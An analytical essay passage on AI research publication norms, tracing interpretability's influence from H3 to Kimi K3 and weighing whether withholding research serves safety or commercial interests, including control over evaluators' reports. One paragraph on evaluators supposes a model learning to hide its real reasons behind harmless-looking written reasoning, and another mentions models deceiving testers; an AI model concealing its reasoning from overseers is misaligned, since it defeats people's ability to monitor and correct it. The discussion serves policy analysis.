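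H3 is built from state space models, which read a text in order and carry forward a summary of fixed size. Existing state space models were worse at language than attention-based models. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small two-layer models an induction-head task and a similar task called associative recall (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022). In associative recall, a model might see "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and have to answer 2, the value that followed the first "a".

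| Task | Random guessing | Best older state space model | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5% | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86% | 99.8% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not reliably recall what came after a particular token or compare tokens that were far apart, so they designed H3 to do both. One part of the layer holds the last few tokens, so when "2" arrives, the layer can detect that "a" came just before it. It then passes the "2" to a second part, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the "2".

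The design also worked on real text. At 125 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 on a collection of web text, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the best older state space model. Lower perplexity means better prediction of the next token. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer. A larger hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

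In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended H3, using small tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to choose their design. With 355 million parameters, Hyena almost matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) and took about a fifth less compute to train. It was 100 times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens and twice as fast at 8,000, but had no advantage on short texts. Poli and colleagues did not test language models above a billion parameters.

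### Did the gains last?

Later in 2023, Chan judged that no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted at scale. Developers often find that extra structure helps small networks but not large ones, and neither H3 nor Hyena had contributed to a leading model. The judgment was reasonable then, but later designs have made it outdated.

Gu and Dao based Mamba partly on H3 and on the induction-head task, but they also found an important weakness in H3. In another test, a model had to remember certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones, and H3 got 57% right. When Gu and Dao replaced its main component with one that selects what to keep based on each token's content, the score rose to 99.7%. *Mamba* treats this selection as a general form of the gates in earlier recurrent networks, which long predate the research on induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*,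 a 2025 survey, credits H3 with closing most of the gap to attention before selection replaced its fixed construction.

The next step drew less on interpretability. A memory of fixed size eventually fills up, and Mamba2, the successor to Mamba, makes room by letting everything in it fade at the same rate. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) combined this with the delta rule, a method from 1960 that overwrites one stored item and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting model scored 30.6% at retrieving facts from real documents, compared with 29.8% for Mamba2 and 37.0% for a transformer. Hybrids with some attention did best, at up to 40.1%.

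*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, refined this design by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates. The team called the result Kimi Delta Attention and used it in a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters. The hybrid outperformed a model that used only full attention and was trained with the same recipe, and it generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens.

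Moonshot then used the design in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model it released in July 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, with Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. The November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said its changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model, but those changes also included better data and several other improvements.

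| Design | Sources that its inventors credit | Largest language model in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| H3 (2022) | Induction heads, linear attention | 2.7 billion parameters (hybrid) |
| Hyena (2023) | H3, interpretability research | Under 1 billion |
| Mamba (2023) | H3, induction-head task | 2.8 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | Mamba2, delta rule | 1.3 billion |
| Kimi Delta Attention (2025) | Gated DeltaNet | 48 billion (hybrid) |

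A line of published designs therefore leads from a safety-motivated paper to a very large model in a little over four years, but the influence of interpretability weakens at each step. Mamba replaced the part of H3 that mattered most, and the papers on the last two designs do not credit induction heads. The tests have lasted better than the components, and *Kimi Linear* still tests its design on a harder version of associative recall, which it describes as closely correlated with language performance.

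Even the tests did not depend entirely on Anthropic's research. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, six years before the induction heads paper. Researchers also knew that attention takes a lot of computation on long texts, so they would have looked for alternatives anyway. Olsson and colleagues added evidence that a simple copying skill might underlie much of what language models learn from context, so designers knew where to look. That may have saved them some months, but nobody has estimated how many.

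*Kimi Linear* also includes a gate with a link to interpretability research. The gate reduces attention heads' tendency to put much of their weight on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. Removing it raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67.

The benefits to safety are also hard to measure. Nanda wrote in 2023 that interpretability research had made little difference to either alignment or capabilities. By then, the research had helped produce a few ways of steering models, such as activation addition, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it runs. None of these provided anything close to the understanding that Bushnaq thought alignment would need.

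Under differential publishing, the induction-heads paper would probably have been considered one of the riskier ones, because it made a foundational claim about how transformers work. If Anthropic had shown it only to trusted alignment researchers, the Stanford group might not have seen it, and H3 might have come later or looked different. But Nanda valued Anthropic's work on transformers for drawing many new researchers into interpretability, and most of those researchers would not have seen the paper either.

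## Do these norms serve AI companies' commercial interests?

For a company that sells AI, a finding that makes models more capable is both an information hazard and a trade secret, and either is a reason not to publish. If Anthropic had kept its research on induction heads private, advocates of withholding might have praised its restraint, but the company would also have had an idea that its rivals lacked. MIRI had no product to improve, so it gained no such advantage by keeping its research private.

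A serious objection to these norms is that outsiders can't tell whether a company that withholds research is being careful or protecting its profits. The company can use the unpublished idea to train its next model while presenting its secrecy as a public service. Academics and non-profits benefit least from the norm but bear most of the burden, because they give up publications that would have helped them get jobs and grants. Once secrecy counts as responsible behaviour, companies may also find it easier to hide things the public ought to know.

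### What critics have argued

The best-known critics objected to restrictions on who may build or release powerful models, a slightly different issue from withholding research. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) objected to a proposal to license the developers of the most advanced models. Many of the people who wrote the proposal had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that companies with full access to a powerful model can use it to build better ones, so a restriction meant for safety would increase their lead. Society would then depend on a few companies with little competition and a strong incentive to take risks.

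Only part of this applies to research findings. A company that keeps a better training method to itself also gains an advantage, and may use the resulting model to find the next method. But rivals can discover the method themselves, whereas they can't get around a government's refusal to grant them a licence.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media in October 2023 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture, or getting rules written to suit their own companies. He added that researchers who warned of catastrophe were helping those who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta was giving away its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) at the time, so it had a commercial interest too.

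The same dispute continued in 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw possible regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. The same is true of published research findings, although Amodei was talking about models.

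*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes people who share ideas about AI risk and have spread through the technology industry, academia and policy organisations. It does not say they are protecting trade secrets. But outsiders have more reason to suspect the argument for withholding research if the people making it belong to the same community as people who work at the companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that few people really trust the industry, or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

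### What companies have said about publishing

In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He was responding to the worry that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use openly shared work to build an unsafe system. In the same email, which OpenAI made public in 2024, he called sharing everything the best short-term strategy for recruitment. Self-interest was therefore a reason for openness at that stage, rather than for the secrecy he was defending on safety grounds.

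By 2023 OpenAI had a valuable product, and its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told the news site The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

Anthropic gave only a safety reason. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published the same month, it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said this research produced the models it used for alignment work. Anthropic released Claude to customers that month, so the research was also improving a commercial product.

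Google DeepMind reportedly restricted publication for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its vetting of research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and that the company wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its work. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing.

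The case supports the objection, because DeepMind did much the same thing for commercial reasons that Anthropic says it does for safety. But it also suggests that companies will keep secrets with or without a safety norm, in which case the norm may add little secrecy.

Some of what DeepMind reportedly held back is harder to justify on safety grounds. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, it included research in which Google's models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A rival cannot learn how to build a stronger system from a poor result, although a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker.

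The companies were still guarding their methods in 2026. In August, Nolan reported a suggestion that DeepMind's tighter rules had made it less attractive to research-minded staff. By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were so worried about leaks that they were negotiating what outside testers of their models could publish.

### Control over evaluators' reports

In September 2026, Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies were worried about their trade secrets.

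They were especially worried about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company and might take what they learn to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can disclose that it has made large cuts.

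The positions were also changing quickly. The sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but one source added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. One contract that Reuters saw let review firms publish confidential details without the consent of the companies already using it.

Withholding an evaluator's findings is very different from withholding a training method, which could help a reader build a more powerful system. A report on how often a finished model deceives its testers is much less useful to an engineer for that purpose, and customers and governments need it to judge the danger. Paul Christiano's argument for sharing test results also applies here. The company also has a stake in what the report concludes, whereas it has no such stake when deciding whether to publish a training method.

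A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a company might reward its model for writing harmless-looking reasoning, and the model might learn to hide its real reasons. To explain why the written reasoning is unreliable, an evaluator would have to reveal something about how the company trained the model. If the company cut that passage and the evaluator disclosed the cut, readers still would not know whether it removed a minor technical detail or the main cause for concern.

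### A test of whether the holder uses the insight

Defenders of withholding can reply that a selfish motive does not make an action harmful. If publishing a method would bring dangerous AI closer, keeping it secret prevents that even if the company's managers care only about shareholders. Defenders can also point to MIRI, a non-profit that expected its policy of withholding research to make hiring and fundraising harder and adopted it anyway, so the case for withholding can't be just a business strategy. But MIRI's sincerity is no evidence that others are sincere, and a company can use a sound argument as a pretext.

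Outsiders can learn more from situations in which safety and profit recommend different things.

| Finding | Best for safety, if the argument for withholding is right | Best for profit |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper way to train powerful models | Withhold it and do not use it | Withhold it and use it |
| Evidence that the company's own model is dangerous | Publish it | Withhold it |
| A safety method that does not help capabilities | Share it, even with rivals | Withhold it if it gives an edge with customers |

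The first row suggests testing whether people who withhold an insight also refrain from using it. Members of the network Nate Soares proposed would pass, because they would promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities, but a company that trains its next model with the insight would fail.

The test matters because a leading company that keeps a method secret but uses it still speeds up AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI would arrive six months sooner if every developer used the method, and four months sooner if only the leading company did. Secrecy alone would then avoid two months of that speedup, and the company would have to stop using the method as well to avoid all six. If only a company far behind the leaders used the method, dangerous AI might arrive just a week or two sooner, so secrecy alone would achieve most of the benefit.

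A company that fails the test may still be acting in good faith. Howard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic say they build the systems they warn about because they don't believe anyone can properly understand the risks without access to the best models. On this view, a careful company should use its secrets to stay at the front. But the claim that careful companies should lead is much stronger than the claim that dangerous findings should stay private. To accept the stronger claim, outsiders need to know how careful the company is, and they can't find out if the company also controls what evaluators publish.

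The test is also hard for outsiders to apply. A model trained with a secret method may look like any other, and a company could secretly break a promise not to use an idea. It is much easier to check whether an organisation trains frontier models at all.

### Does secrecy between rivals still slow the field?

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all direct competitors. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI.

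Companies can delay the transfer of knowledge to competitors when researchers change jobs. DeepMind has kept some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Employees who have signed confidentiality agreements may also be careful about details. But researchers can't easily forget which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months of experiments.

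A rival can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Keeping training methods secret gives little protection against this, because the rival needs only the answers, which the company has to show to customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation attempts.

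A rumour that a rival might get there first can make a company work faster, even if it reveals none of the rival's methods. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, when OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Conjecture had a similar danger in mind when it treated even its interest in a technique as a secret.

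Secrecy between rivals probably still slows the field somewhat, because hiring someone who knows an idea or repeating the experiments takes longer than reading a paper. But ideas leak mainly to other leading companies, which have the chips to use them and the money to hire the people who know them. University researchers and small safety groups are more likely to be left out, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of withholding want.

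The Next Web reported that the chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai criticised DeepMind's rules for slowing innovation. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly would see that as a benefit. The stronger complaint from a safety perspective is that such rules may slow outside scrutiny more than they slow DeepMind's competitors.

### Separating evidence from methods

Computer security has a long history of similar disputes. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how technology companies cited trade secrets and innovation to argue against openness. Openness grew anyway, and does not appear to have crippled the industry. Researchers who find a flaw now commonly tell the developer first and delay publication to allow time for a fix.

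Delaying publication would work well for many evaluators' findings, because a developer can fix a flaw before attackers read about it. It would work less well for training methods, since a powerful method is just as powerful after the delay. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that computer security has no counterpart to the fear of an existential risk from spreading AI tools.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a scheme with four levels of disclosure that treats evidence for safety claims separately from details that would help someone build or misuse a system. Drug companies similarly publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how to make the drug.

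| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results and a summary of what is uncertain |
| Public with redactions | The public material without sensitive prompts, weights or attack details, and a logged reason for the cuts |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who try to reproduce or break the result |
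| Delayed release | At first, only the fact that something is being held back and why; the rest when the risk falls or safeguards exist |

Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity", and so proposes a review committee for each restriction. The committee would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert. It would have to describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider milder measures, choose a level of restriction and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public log would name the committee members and the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

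The procedure could expose some pretexts, because a company whose only reason was profit would struggle to describe a plausible misuse. But Navaie also accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate reason for limiting disclosure, and the committee asks only about misuse. A company could avoid the committee's questions by admitting that it was protecting a trade secret. Outsiders would then know its motive but still not see the material.

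The scheme also does not stop a company from using what it withholds. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Stephen Casper came closer to addressing this. Like Neel Nanda, he thought researchers should often avoid work too risky to publish, but he added that those who do it should be "divested from potential windfalls". A researcher without company shares would have less reason to exaggerate a finding's hazards to protect a product, or to play them down to use the finding. A commenter suggested legal agreements in which readers promise not to use a finding for capabilities work without its authors' permission.

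Casper's condition would be hard to meet at the leading companies, where stock is a large part of what attracts researchers. People at universities and non-profits are more likely to meet it, but they often lack access to the most capable models. A company could pay a separate team fixed salaries and no shares, but it would still own the team's findings and could profit from them unless it agreed not to use them.
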